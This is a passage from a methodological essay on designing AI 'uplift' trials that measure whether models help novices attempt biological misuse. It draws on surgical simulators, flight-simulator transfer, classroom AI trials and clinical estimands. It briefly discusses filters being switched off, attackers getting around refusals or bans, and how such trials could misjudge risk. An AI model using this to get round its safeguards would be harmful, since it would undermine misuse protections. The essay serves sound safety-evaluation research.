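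The evidence on extrapolation is unusually good. Scores in the box correlated at 0.77 to 0.81 with ratings of the same surgeons removing gallbladders from patients, so the two measures share about 59% to 66% of their variation. The correlation with supervisors' grades for a whole period of training was lower, at 0.51.

To test the pass/fail decision, researchers compared possible pass marks with performance in the operating theatre. Among 40 surgeons of mixed experience, a pass mark of 70 correctly identified 91% of those who operated at an experienced surgeon's level and 86% of those who didn't. But Zendejas and colleagues found no study of whether the examination benefits trainees or patients. *Threefold increased bile duct injury rate is associated with less surgeon experience* (2014) examined insurance claims for 53,632 gallbladder removals and found bile duct injuries in 0.47% of operations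 by certified surgeons and 0.14% of those by uncertified ones. The certified surgeons had been in practice for about 6 years on average and the others for about 21, so the comparison can't show whether certification helped or hurt.

All this evidence concerns differences between people. As with medical surrogates, only a separate test can show whether a change in scores carries over to real life, and surgical researchers can run one. In a randomized trial that Seymour and colleagues cite, junior surgeons who practised in the box until they reached a target score gained 6.1 points on a 25-point rating of their operations on patients, while the control group gained 1.8.

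Such gains often shrink outside the simulator. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) pooled studies of training in which people practise until they reach a set standard. Compared with other simulation training, this training had a large effect on measured skill, but only small effects on how trainees worked in clinical practice and on patient outcomes.

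### Why one task gives a poor estimate

Cook and Hatala report that studies of medical assessment repeatedly find that performance on one task doesn't predict performance on another. Testers call this case specificity. A doctor may have treated many people with chest pain and few with dizziness, so their score depends partly on the luck of which case they get. Adding raters doesn't remove this luck, because they all watch the same case.

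More cases do. If r is the typical correlation between two tasks, the reliability of an average over n tasks is:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If a single task has a reliability of 0.2, five tasks together have a reliability of 0.56 and sixteen have 0.8. This is why many medical schools send candidates through a dozen or more short stations instead of watching them treat one patient at length.

Five tasks are enough for the surgical examination, probably because they draw on the same few hand skills. But if five tasks together have a reliability of 0.77, the formula gives a single task a reliability of only about 0.40. A score can't be expected to correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. The correlation between a one-task examination and ratings of real operations could therefore be at most about 0.63, well below the observed correlation of 0.77.

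In an uplift study, the effect of AI can also vary between tasks, as it may have in Active Site's trial. Suppose a model's true effects on a family of tasks have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A study of one randomly chosen task would then leave the average effect uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, no matter how many people took part. Using four tasks would reduce that to about 10 points.

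Most teams have the resources for only a few laboratory tasks. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested standardized task libraries, which would let several teams draw on the same tasks and combine their results. This would help more than each team running a larger trial of a single task of its own.

### Flight simulators and the transfer effectiveness ratio

Aviation regulators inspect a simulator before they give pilots credit for training in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration grades full flight simulators from level A to level D. The operator has to show that the simulator's responses to the controls match, within set tolerances, those recorded in test flights of the real aircraft. The agency's own pilots then try the simulator. In a level D simulator, experienced pilots can do nearly all the training for a type of airliner that is new to them.

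Qualification establishes that the device behaves like the aircraft. Finding out whether people learn from it takes an experiment. One group trains only in the aircraft, another trains in the simulator first, and both then fly the aircraft until they reach the same standard. The transfer effectiveness ratio, which the psychologist Stanley Roscoe developed in the 1970s, compares them:

(control group's aircraft hours − simulator group's aircraft hours) / simulator hours

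Suppose the control group needs 10 hours in the aircraft, and people who have spent 8 hours in the simulator need 6. The ratio is (10 − 6) / 8 = 0.5, so each simulator hour saves half an hour of flying. That is worthwhile if an hour in the simulator costs less than half as much as an hour in the aircraft.

The ratio usually falls as simulator time increases, because people learn the easy things first. If 16 hours in the simulator brought the aircraft time down to 5 hours, the overall ratio would be 5/16, or 0.31, and the last 8 hours would have saved only one hour of flying. A negative ratio would mean that pilots had learned habits in the simulator that they had to unlearn in the aircraft.

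Both figures in the numerator come from flying the real aircraft, and misuse research has nothing equivalent. Aviation has had a milder version of this problem with stalls, in which the wings lose lift. Test pilots seldom took airliners deep into a stall, so simulator makers had little data on how the aircraft behaved there. A simulator could pass every comparison with normal flight and still behave wrongly in a deep stall. After several fatal accidents, the Federal Aviation Administration tightened its requirements for simulating stalls in 2016.

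### Physical resemblance and the demands of a task

Scores on a training box with pegs in it predict performance in real laparoscopic surgery, even though the box looks nothing like a patient. This is probably because both require people to judge depth from a flat picture, steer instruments that pivot at the point of entry so that the tip moves opposite to the hand, and work with little sense of touch. Researchers call this similarity in demands functional fidelity. They distinguish it from physical fidelity, which is how closely a simulator looks and feels like the real thing.

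Steigerwald, Park and colleagues (2015) compared a cheap box trainer with a sophisticated virtual-reality simulator in *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics may not correlate*. Fourteen first-year trainees with almost no laparoscopic experience used both, and each removed the gallbladder of a live pig. Their box trainer scores explained none of the variation in how well they operated, and none of the five virtual-reality tasks predicted it significantly. The best virtual-reality task explained 49% of the variation, but that figure came from combining three measurements, and three random numbers would explain about 23% on average in a group of 14.

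The study is too small to show which simulator is better. With 14 people, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.53 to 0.53. That range includes moderate correlations but is hard to reconcile with the 0.77 found among surgeons of mixed experience.

Steigerwald and colleagues suggest that the novices were too alike for either test to separate them. This is plausible because a correlation of 0.77 would fall to about 0.37 in a group whose scores were spread only a third as widely. However, the trainees' operating scores had a standard deviation of 6.7, which doesn't look narrow on a scale from 5 to 25. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that uplift studies, which mostly recruit novices, can't assume that a task that can rank people across a whole profession can also rank beginners.

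Motion platforms, which tilt and shake a simulator's cockpit, are aviation's best-known example of spending money on realism. Experiments on whether they improve later flying have given mixed results. Designers of uplift studies must similarly decide how much to spend on a realistic laboratory. A real laboratory is worth the money if it makes people handle materials and recover from mistakes, which a written test doesn't.

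An uplift task also has to keep the parts of the real work that AI might make easier. Two versions of a task could rank people in the same order but produce different estimates of how much AI helps, for example if participants have to find their own materials in only one of them.

### A validity argument for a harmless stand-in task

The table lists what a developer would have to assume at each step to conclude from a trial like Active Site's that its model needs no stronger safeguards against biological misuse by novices.

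| Inference | Assumption | Evidence the developer could collect | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A pass means that the participant produced a sample that met the standard | Blind scoring, repeat tests of the same samples, supervision | Control participants secretly use AI |
| Generalization | AI has a similar effect on other tasks of the same kind | Several tasks for each skill, repeated trials | The chosen tasks happen to be ones on which the model gives bad advice |
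| Extrapolation | AI has a similar effect on a real attempt to cause harm | Experts' comparison of the demands, harmless trials in harsher conditions | AI helps most with something the trial left out |
| Decision | An effect below a chosen limit makes stronger safeguards unnecessary | A limit fixed in advance, with the cost of each kind of error | The limit is too generous, or people learn to get more from the model after release |

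Scoring is the strongest step in the validity argument when the endpoint is a physical sample, but it is much weaker for written plans because a participant may hand in the model's text. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition in which the AI does the task alone. If the model scores as well alone as people do with its help, the result may show only that the model writes good plans, and the developer would still not know whether its users could carry one out.

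Generalization is currently weak, but more funding can improve it. A developer could add tasks, repeat the trial, and check whether the effect of AI persists.

Extrapolation is the weakest step. Researchers found the surgical examination's correlation of 0.77 by watching the same people operate on patients. The developer cannot watch real attempts, so it can gather only indirect evidence, however much it spends. Experts can list the demands of a real attempt and identify which of them the simulated task shares. Researchers can also make a harmless task gradually less convenient, for example by giving participants a budget instead of a stocked laboratory, and see whether the effect of AI changes. A large change would give strong reason to distrust the original result. A stable effect would give some support, but every version of the task would still be legal and involve willing participants.

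This weakness also affects the decision, and later experience is unlikely to correct it. A surgical board that sees a worrying pattern in insurance claims can investigate and change its examination. A developer may not discover that it underestimated its model until an attack occurs, and it may never discover an overestimate.

In practice, a safety margin can allow for the difference between the stand-in task and the real one. If a developer could accept a doubling of novices' real-life success, but experts thought the real risk ratio might be 1.5 times the one measured on the stand-in, the trial would have to show a ratio below 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Active Site's primary result falls well short of that, since it couldn't rule out even a doubling. The factor of 1.5 would be a judgment, because nobody can measure it.

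## Assisted performance and retained learning as different outcomes

AI can improve what people do with its help while weakening what they can do without it, so designers of uplift studies have to decide which to measure. A surgeon who passes the laparoscopic examination can use that skill in the operating theatre, but someone who passes an uplift study's task with a chatbot may be unable to repeat it without one.

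Psychologists have studied the difference between learning and performance for decades. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer (the use of a skill in new contexts). Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards. It rises and falls with temporary conditions such as fatigue, so it is often a poor guide to learning.

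Learning can happen without any visible change in performance. In 1930 the psychologists Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day and gave one group no food for reaching the end until day 11. Until then, these rats made as many errors as rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, their errors quickly fell to the level of rats fed from the start, because they had already been learning the maze without it.

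Good performance can also hide poor learning. In 1979 Shea and Morgan taught people three arm movements. One group practised each movement 18 times in a row, while another did the same number of trials in random order. The first group was faster during practice, but the second was faster overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later. Half of each group took the test with the movements in blocks, and half took it in random order. Random practice led to better results on both kinds of test, so its benefit didn't come only from practice resembling the test.

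To measure learning, researchers wait until the temporary effects of practice have faded, usually for at least a day in studies of movement, and then test people without any help they had during practice. An AI trial needs to do both, because a test without AI straight after practice shows what people can do unaided but not how much of it will last.

### A school mathematics trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared students' results with and without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students worked on practice problems without AI, some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some used a guarded version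 that gave hints without revealing the answer. All the students then took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with the guarded version solved 127% more than students without AI and did about as well as them on the test.

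Assisted performance was a bad surrogate for learning here. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores but lowered test scores, and the guarded version's much larger practice gain disappeared on the test. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, as the paper was first called, suggests that students used the chatbot as a crutch. The guarded version's results fit that explanation, since it withheld the answers and largely avoided the harm. But students took the test in the same session as the practice, so the trial provides little evidence about what they remembered weeks later.

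The students who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Asking them would therefore not have revealed the problem. To measure what people have retained, an uplift study has to test them.

### A trial with management consultants

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues from Boston University, OpenAI and the consulting firm BCG studied adults doing unfamiliar work. They gave BCG consultants data science tasks that the firm would normally assign to a specialist. They designed the tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction, so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone.

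Each consultant attempted two of the three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The treatment group had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group had 20 minutes of training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Data scientists working without AI set the benchmark.

In a study by Wiles and colleagues, consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. Those who already had some coding skill matched the study's data scientists in coding and statistics. Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the study found no evidence that the treatment group did better. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while someone wears it.

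The comparison may be right, but the evidence on retained learning is weaker than the evidence on assisted performance. Three hours is little time to learn data science, and the final questions tested knowledge, not whether people could do the tasks again unaided. Finding no difference also doesn't show that the two groups had learned equally little. The trial involved 986 consultants, the paper's headline sample is 573, and only 487 submitted work for scoring. If ChatGPT affected who submitted, the groups whose work was scored may no longer have been comparable.

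The treatment group was also worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. People who misjudge a model this way may follow its bad advice, which would limit their assisted performance on harder tasks.

### The Maryland trial and its critics

In autumn 2025 the University of Maryland tested an AI study assistant before offering it to the whole university. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomized within each group. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, adds that 15 of the instructors received the assistant, a version of GPT-4o that drew on materials the instructor chose.

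Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have replaced other ways of engaging with the course. Nearly three-quarters of the students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on their own work.

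Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the assistant could have had such effects. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), he notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those users had a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science or engineering courses. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. With so little use, he would have expected an effect close to zero.

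The arithmetic supports him, because it is not believable that the whole effect came from the 15% who used the assistant. Their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37/0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, and their participation by 6 standard deviations.

The estimates could still reflect a real effect if access changed something other than use. An official assistant might have encouraged students to turn to other chatbots, or instructors might have taught differently. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers randomized only 30 instructors, so a few strict graders on one side could shift the result despite the large number of students. If class averages vary between instructors with a standard deviation of 0.4 for reasons unrelated to AI, a simple comparison of 15 instructors with 15 others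 is uncertain by about 0.29 in either direction. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of that variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

Even a reliable effect on grades would be hard to interpret, because a final grade usually combines homework, where students can get help, with exams, where they often can't. Students in both groups could also use other AI tools. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university's provost, who co-wrote the paper, said the study had produced no clear findings. The university has not yet released the assistant more widely. The trial provides better evidence of how few students take up such a tool than of how AI affects learning.

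### Other evidence on what people retain

Much of the evidence on AI in schools is recent. Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 papers with credible causal evidence in its November 2026 review, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools, where there had been none before. The review warns against generalizing even these results to American schools as a whole.

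Some trials have found that people learn from AI. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a trial in which 334 university students prepared for an exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial of LearnLM, a Google system whose messages a human tutor checked before students saw them. Among 165 students, those who had LearnLM's help solved 66% of problems on later topics, compared with 61% after help from human tutors alone and 56% after fixed hints. This trial came closer than most to testing transfer, because the topics had changed.

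Longer studies have had mixed results. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, found that Khan Academy's exercises and AI tutor together raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. That is similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice alone, so the AI may have added little. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, describes a study by Strömberg, Lei and Wu of about 27,000 Chinese secondary students. After five months of using AI, about half of the users were having it do all their homework, and scores on closed-book tests fell. The study was not randomized, however, and students who chose to have AI do their homework may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

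The Education Endowment Foundation plans to use delayed tests in two trials in 2027. One would test pupils in England without AI one to two weeks after a science revision session, and the other would measure what pupils remember of a biology topic after about three weeks.

AI seems to improve learning when it makes users do the work and harm learning when it does the work for them, though the trials so far differ in too many other ways to be sure. Uplift studies can't simply use an estimate from schools. Someone trying to cause harm would probably ask an ordinary chatbot for answers, which resembles the condition with the worst results in the Turkish trial. But that person might also be more determined to learn than a teenager doing set exercises.

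### Randomizing access in training and again at the test

Researchers can measure both outcomes in one trial by extending Shea and Morgan's design. They randomize AI access during training, then randomize it again for a later test on a task nobody has practised. This produces four groups. Let Y(train, test) be a group's success rate at the test, with 1 for access and 0 for none:

- **Assisted effect** = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0). This is the gain from having AI at the test, for people who trained without it.
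- **Retained effect** = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). This is the difference that training with AI makes to people who take the test without it.
- **Interaction** = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]. This is how much more people gain from AI at the test if they also trained with it.

The three add up to Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), the difference between having AI throughout and never having it. Most uplift studies measure only this total. Active Site's participants had AI for all eight weeks or not at all, so the possible benefit in cell culture could have come from advice they needed every time, or from technique they would have kept after losing access to AI.

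Suppose researchers put 100 people in each group and find these success rates:

| | Tested without AI | Tested with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 20% | 35% |
| Trained with AI | 14% | 44% |

The assisted effect is 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points, and the retained effect is 14 − 20 = −6 points. The interaction is (44 − 14) − (35 − 20) = 15 points. These three add up to 24 points, the difference between 44% and 20%.

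A positive interaction can mean that people learned to use the AI well, that they came to depend on it, or both. In this example it is both, because training with AI raised success by 9 points among people who had AI at the test and lowered it by 6 points among those who didn't. A negative interaction would suggest that people had already learned in training the information the AI could provide at the test.

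The design needs many participants. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −2 to 32 points, so the trial couldn't rule out an interaction of zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point interaction at the 5% level, researchers would need about 260 people per group, for a total nearly seven times the number Active Site recruited. The total effect is easier to detect, so a smaller trial could make it the primary endpoint and report the other effects as estimates.

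As in Active Site's main analysis, researchers should include everyone they randomized, even people who drop out before the test. They also need different people in each of the four conditions, because anything a person learns in one condition can bias their result in the next.

### Which outcome matters for misuse

Assisted performance matters most if an attacker can keep using the AI, which will often be the case. An attacker can open another account or switch to another company's model, and nobody can withdraw a model that the attacker has downloaded. An attacker may also be able to use a phone or laptop in a laboratory. An uplift study that tested people only without AI could therefore be badly misleading. In the Turkish trial, such a test would have made the ordinary chatbot look harmful to its users' abilities, though they solved 48% more problems while they had it.

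Retained skill matters when people lose access to an AI model or have no time to consult it. A developer might ban a user, or a new filter might block requests that the old one allowed. In hands-on work, people also need to notice small mistakes and correct them quickly, which they may have to do from memory.

The value of a ban depends on the retained effect. In the example above, banning someone who trained with AI lowers their chance of success from 44% to 14%. If training with AI had instead raised unaided success to 35%, the ban would lower their chance only to 35%. A trial that gave people AI throughout would show the same 24-point effect in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from that trial whether bans are a strong or weak safeguard.

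A negative retained effect is also less reassuring than it looks, because it compares people who trained with AI to people who trained for just as long without it. Without a chatbot's encouragement, an attacker might never have started training, or might have given up in the first week. Even inefficient practice with AI could leave that person more capable than no training at all.

An attacker who loses access to an AI model still has any answers they saved. Researchers should therefore decide before a trial whether participants in the condition without AI may bring notes from training, and ideally test some with notes and some without. If participants with notes keep most of the gain they had with AI, banning an attacker from the model does little, even if the attacker has learned nothing.

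## Pragmatic and explanatory trial designs

Whether participants may bring notes to a test, or use AI during it, depends on what the researchers want to find out. In 1967 the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued that most medical trials were badly formulated because their designers had confused two purposes. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment can work under favourable, controlled conditions, usually to check a theory of how it works. A pragmatic trial tests what the treatment does under the conditions in which doctors would use it, to help them choose between treatments.

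### The radiotherapy example

Schwartz and Lellouch's main example, as retold in the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, is a drug that might make a cancer more sensitive to radiotherapy. Patients take the drug for 30 days and then have radiotherapy. The control group has radiotherapy alone, and the trial's designers must decide when to start it.

An explanatory trial would test whether the drug makes radiotherapy work better, so the control patients should also wait until day 31 to start radiotherapy, leaving the drug as the only difference between the groups. A pragmatic trial would test which treatment to offer, so the control patients should start radiotherapy at once, because doctors wouldn't delay it for a month without a reason. The drug could do well in the explanatory trial and badly in the pragmatic one if the month's delay does more harm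 than the drug does good.

Uplift studies involve the same choice. Active Site gave everyone its four-hour course in using AI, including the control group, which then had no access to AI. This is an explanatory choice because it keeps the groups alike in everything except access. Giving everyone the course probably mattered little in a trial with 156 hours of laboratory time. Blocking AI for the control group mattered more, because people who can't get a new model will often use an older one. A pragmatic trial of a model released in late 2026 would therefore let the control group use the models already available.

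An explanatory trial uses a placebo to remove the effect of people's beliefs, while a pragmatic trial counts that effect as part of the treatment. In 1780 the physician Franz Mesmer, who said he could heal people with a force called animal magnetism, proposed an open comparison between his patients and those of ordinary doctors. A French royal commission instead ran blinded tests and found no sign that the force existed. Mesmer's comparison might still have shown that his patients felt better. If having a chatbot makes people confident enough to keep trying, a researcher studying the quality of the model's advice would want to remove that effect. A researcher studying misuse would want to keep it, because confidence could help an attacker too.

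Schwartz and Lellouch would include patients who stopped treatment in the analysis of a pragmatic trial, because patients also stop in ordinary practice. They would exclude such patients from the analysis of an explanatory trial as unsuited to the treatment. Regulators later came to oppose these exclusions. When a statistician added the excluded patients back into the analysis of one heart drug trial, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Including all patients in the analysis is now standard, even in explanatory trials.

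Schwartz and Lellouch also thought that pragmatic trials, unlike explanatory ones, should guard only against picking the worse treatment. If two treatments are equally good, it doesn't matter which one a doctor picks. Designing a trial this way more than halves the number of patients needed, though the idea never caught on. It would be dangerous in misuse research, because it means concluding that whichever group did better had the better condition. Active Site's control group did slightly better than its AI group, so a developer following this rule would conclude that AI doesn't help. Even if AI had doubled the true success rate, the AI group would have done worse in about 6% of trials of that size.

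### Two trials of the same drug

Two trials published in 1986 gave heart attack patients the same dose of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. The pragmatic trial, GISSI, randomized 11,806 patients in 176 coronary care units, over 90% of the units in Italy. It had few exclusions and no placebo, and hospitals otherwise treated patients as usual. Within 21 days, 10.7% of patients given streptokinase had died, compared with 13% of those not given it. The more explanatory trial, ISAM, had about 1,700 patients, used a placebo, and took only patients who reached a specialist hospital within six hours. It found no significant difference in deaths, and its report emphasized blood tests of damage to the heart muscle.

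ISAM combined an explanatory design with a pragmatic outcome, death. Close control is expensive, which keeps a trial small, and deaths are too rare for a small trial to reliably detect a difference. At GISSI's death rates, a trial of ISAM's size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the benefit that GISSI found. Active Site's closely supervised trial was also too small for its endpoint.

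### The PRECIS-2 tool

Most trials are partly explanatory and partly pragmatic. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) gives designers a way to check that each design choice suits the trial's purpose. Designers score nine features of the trial, called domains, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) by comparing them with the care patients would usually get.

Loudon and colleagues suggest an eligibility score of 2 for a trial in Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, because a hospital specialist had to confirm a diagnosis that family doctors usually make themselves. They give a 5 to a South African trial that accepted a rough diagnosis of asthma, because the rural clinics it was meant for had no testing machines. For a treatment meant to prevent falls in elderly people, the number of falls is a pragmatic outcome and bone density is an explanatory one. A high score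 isn't better than a low one, and the scores don't measure whether the comparison between groups is fair.

Reviewers have also begun to score published trials this way. Willis, Shiely and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool*, had two pairs of trained raters score 30 trials that cited PRECIS-2. The trials were mostly pragmatic in design, but the raters often disagreed about the details. Kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, reached only 0.32 and 0.33 in the two best domains. Letting each pair settle on a joint score didn't improve agreement.

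In eight of the nine domains, raters were within one point of each other more than 70% of the time, but two people choosing scores at random would be that close 52% of the time. Willis and colleagues suggest a three-point scale for scoring published trials. Loudon and colleagues designed the tool for planning trials, where disagreement does less harm because it shows a team what it still has to discuss.

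### Scoring the Active Site trial

The scores below are informal judgments based on the methods that Hong and colleagues describe. Active Site did not assign them, and another rater could easily differ by a point. "Usual conditions" here means the conditions a novice would work under if they decided to try such work with AI, using whatever equipment and help they could find.

| Domain | Question | What Active Site did | Score |
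|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Are participants like the people who would use AI this way? | Took adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, but only if they were free for the whole study | 3 |
| Recruitment | How much extra effort went into finding them? | Advertised, paid by the hour and gave a bonus for finishing | 1 |
| Setting | How different is the place? | Used one fully equipped laboratory | 1 |
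| Organization | What resources and expertise did the trial add? | Supplied materials, leading AI models without filters and a course in using AI, but no laboratory teaching | 2 |
| Flexibility of delivery | How freely could people use the AI? | Let them choose models and methods and try as often as they liked, but only during sessions and without outside help | 4 |
| Flexibility of adherence | How hard did the organizers push people to keep to the plan? | Let them use AI as little as they liked, but tracked attendance and rewarded finishing | 3 |
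| Follow-up | How closely did researchers watch? | Ran surveys and logged computer use throughout | 1 |
| Primary outcome | Does the outcome matter in real life? | Scored physical samples, but from harmless stand-in tasks | 2 |
| Primary analysis | Does it include everyone? | Included everyone randomized | 5 |

Participants used AI much as they might have at home. Some barely used it, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) in eight weeks. But they worked for four hours a day in a laboratory they hadn't had to find or pay for, and they weren't allowed to message anyone for help or study the subject in the evenings.

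In medicine, a low score usually means that the trial gave the treatment a better chance of working than it would have in practice. This isn't true of all of Active Site's low scores. The supplied laboratory made success easier, but the fixed hours and the ban on outside help probably made it harder. The trial therefore tested neither ordinary conditions nor the best ones.

### Estimands and intercurrent events

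The terms "pragmatic" and "explanatory" are too vague to define exactly what a trial measures. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an asthma trial whose analysis sounds pragmatic because it included everyone randomized. However, the investigators discarded measurements taken after a patient had stopped the drug or needed emergency treatment, and filled the gaps with a statistical model. They were therefore estimating what would have happened if everyone had kept taking the drug and nobody had needed other treatment.

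To prevent such confusion, regulators in Europe, the United States and several other places now require companies to state an estimand, a precise description of the effect a trial aims to estimate. An estimand specifies the population, the treatments compared, the endpoint, the summary measure (such as a difference or a ratio) and how to handle intercurrent events. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) describes the framework, which comes from an international council that sets standards for drug trials.

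An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and either changes what the outcome means or prevents it from existing. A patient might switch drugs, for example, or die before the final measurement. Researchers can handle each kind of event in one of five ways:

- **Treatment policy:** use the outcome as it is, whether or not the event happened.
- **Hypothetical:** estimate what the outcome would have been without the event.
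- **Composite:** make the event part of the outcome, usually by counting it as a failure.
- **While on treatment:** use the outcome up to the time of the event.
- **Principal stratum:** estimate the effect only for people who would not have had the event in either group.

Missing data are a separate problem from interrupted treatment. If a patient stops taking a drug, researchers must decide whether they want to know the outcome with or without the interruption. If a patient moves away and nobody can measure the outcome, the researchers know what they wanted to measure but have to estimate it.

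In their analysis plan, Hong and colleagues specified the treatment policy strategy for dropout, withdrawal and rule-breaking in the primary endpoint, and a hypothetical strategy for the time people took to succeed. Counting everyone who left as a failure is arguably closer to a composite strategy, but the difference is small here because people who left also lost access to the laboratory.

### Two estimands for one uplift study

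One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with AI now from how well they might do a few years after a model's release, when they have become much better at using it. A single study can estimate both by comparing two AI groups with the same control group, which has only the internet. One AI group gets the model as released to the public. The other gets the same model with its filters off, along with several weeks of training for participants and prompts written by experts.

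| | Typical use now | Skilled use |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with at most two weeks of laboratory experience | The same |
| Conditions compared | An offer of the public model, against an offer of the internet alone | An offer of the unfiltered model with training and expert prompts, against an offer of the internet alone |
| Endpoint | Success at all the core tasks within eight weeks | The same |
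| Summary measure | Difference in success rates | The same |
| A participant gives up | Count as a failure (composite) | Estimate the result if they had continued (hypothetical) |
| A control participant secretly uses AI | Keep the result (treatment policy) | Estimate the result without AI (hypothetical) |
| The model refuses a request | Keep the result, whatever the person does next (treatment policy) | Estimate the result if the model had answered (hypothetical) |

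Suppose the model refuses to help a participant in week three, and she gives up in week four. In a study of typical use, this counts as a failure that the refusal may have caused, and a developer wants to know whether its filters have that effect. Her failure is weak evidence about skilled use, because a determined person might have got around the refusal and kept going.

Estimating hypothetical results requires assumptions, so it is better to prevent refusals and dropout than to correct for them later. Turning the filters off removes most refusals, and good pay reduces dropout. For people who still leave, researchers can assume they would have done as well as similar people who stayed, then check how much the estimate depends on that assumption. In Active Site's AI group, 13 people left or missed too many sessions. If all 13 had stayed and succeeded, the group's success rate would have been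 22% instead of 5.2%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much dropout alone could change a skilled-use estimate.

Control participants who break the rules by using AI cause problems under both estimands. Removing them would upset the balance that randomization created, since they may be the most resourceful people in the group. Keeping them makes sense when estimating the effect of typical use only if people outside the trial would do the same. If a few people secretly use AI and the rest obey the rules, the control group represents neither a world without AI nor one in which people choose freely. Logging AI use at least lets researchers see how large the problem is.

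Some events, such as a model update halfway through the study, will surprise the researchers. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of unresolved points about the framework, includes the view that the treatment policy strategy can cover events nobody listed in advance, while the other strategies require researchers to name them. For skilled use, researchers should therefore specify in the plan what happens if the model changes.

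The two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose 7% of people succeed with the internet alone, 10% with typical use of AI and 25% with skilled use. By the usual formula, a study would need about 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the skilled-use effect, but about 1,350 per group for the typical-use effect. A trial the size of Active Site's could detect the skilled-use effect but would almost certainly miss the typical-use effect.

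Active Site's design falls between pragmatic and explanatory. Active Site switched the filters off, as a study of skilled use should, but gave participants only four hours of training and then let them use AI as they pleased. The result may overstate what novices could have done with the filtered models on sale in mid-2025, and understate what they could have done with better training.

### Usual and ideal conditions for an attacker

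Neither a pragmatic nor an explanatory design suits misuse research very well. A pragmatic trial has to copy the usual conditions, and nobody knows what those are for an attacker. Loudon and colleagues advise designers to leave a domain blank when unsure of its score. If Active Site's trial were scored against a real attacker's circumstances, at least eligibility, recruitment, setting and organization would be blank, and researchers can't recruit attackers to work out the scores.

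An explanatory trial is more useful for misuse research because it errs on the side of caution. Doctors' main complaint about these trials is that ideal conditions make treatments look better than they are, but in misuse research the same bias would overstate the risk. *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials* argues that a treatment that doesn't work under favourable conditions won't work in practice either. A developer could reason the same way if well-trained people gained almost nothing from an unfiltered model, even with expert help.

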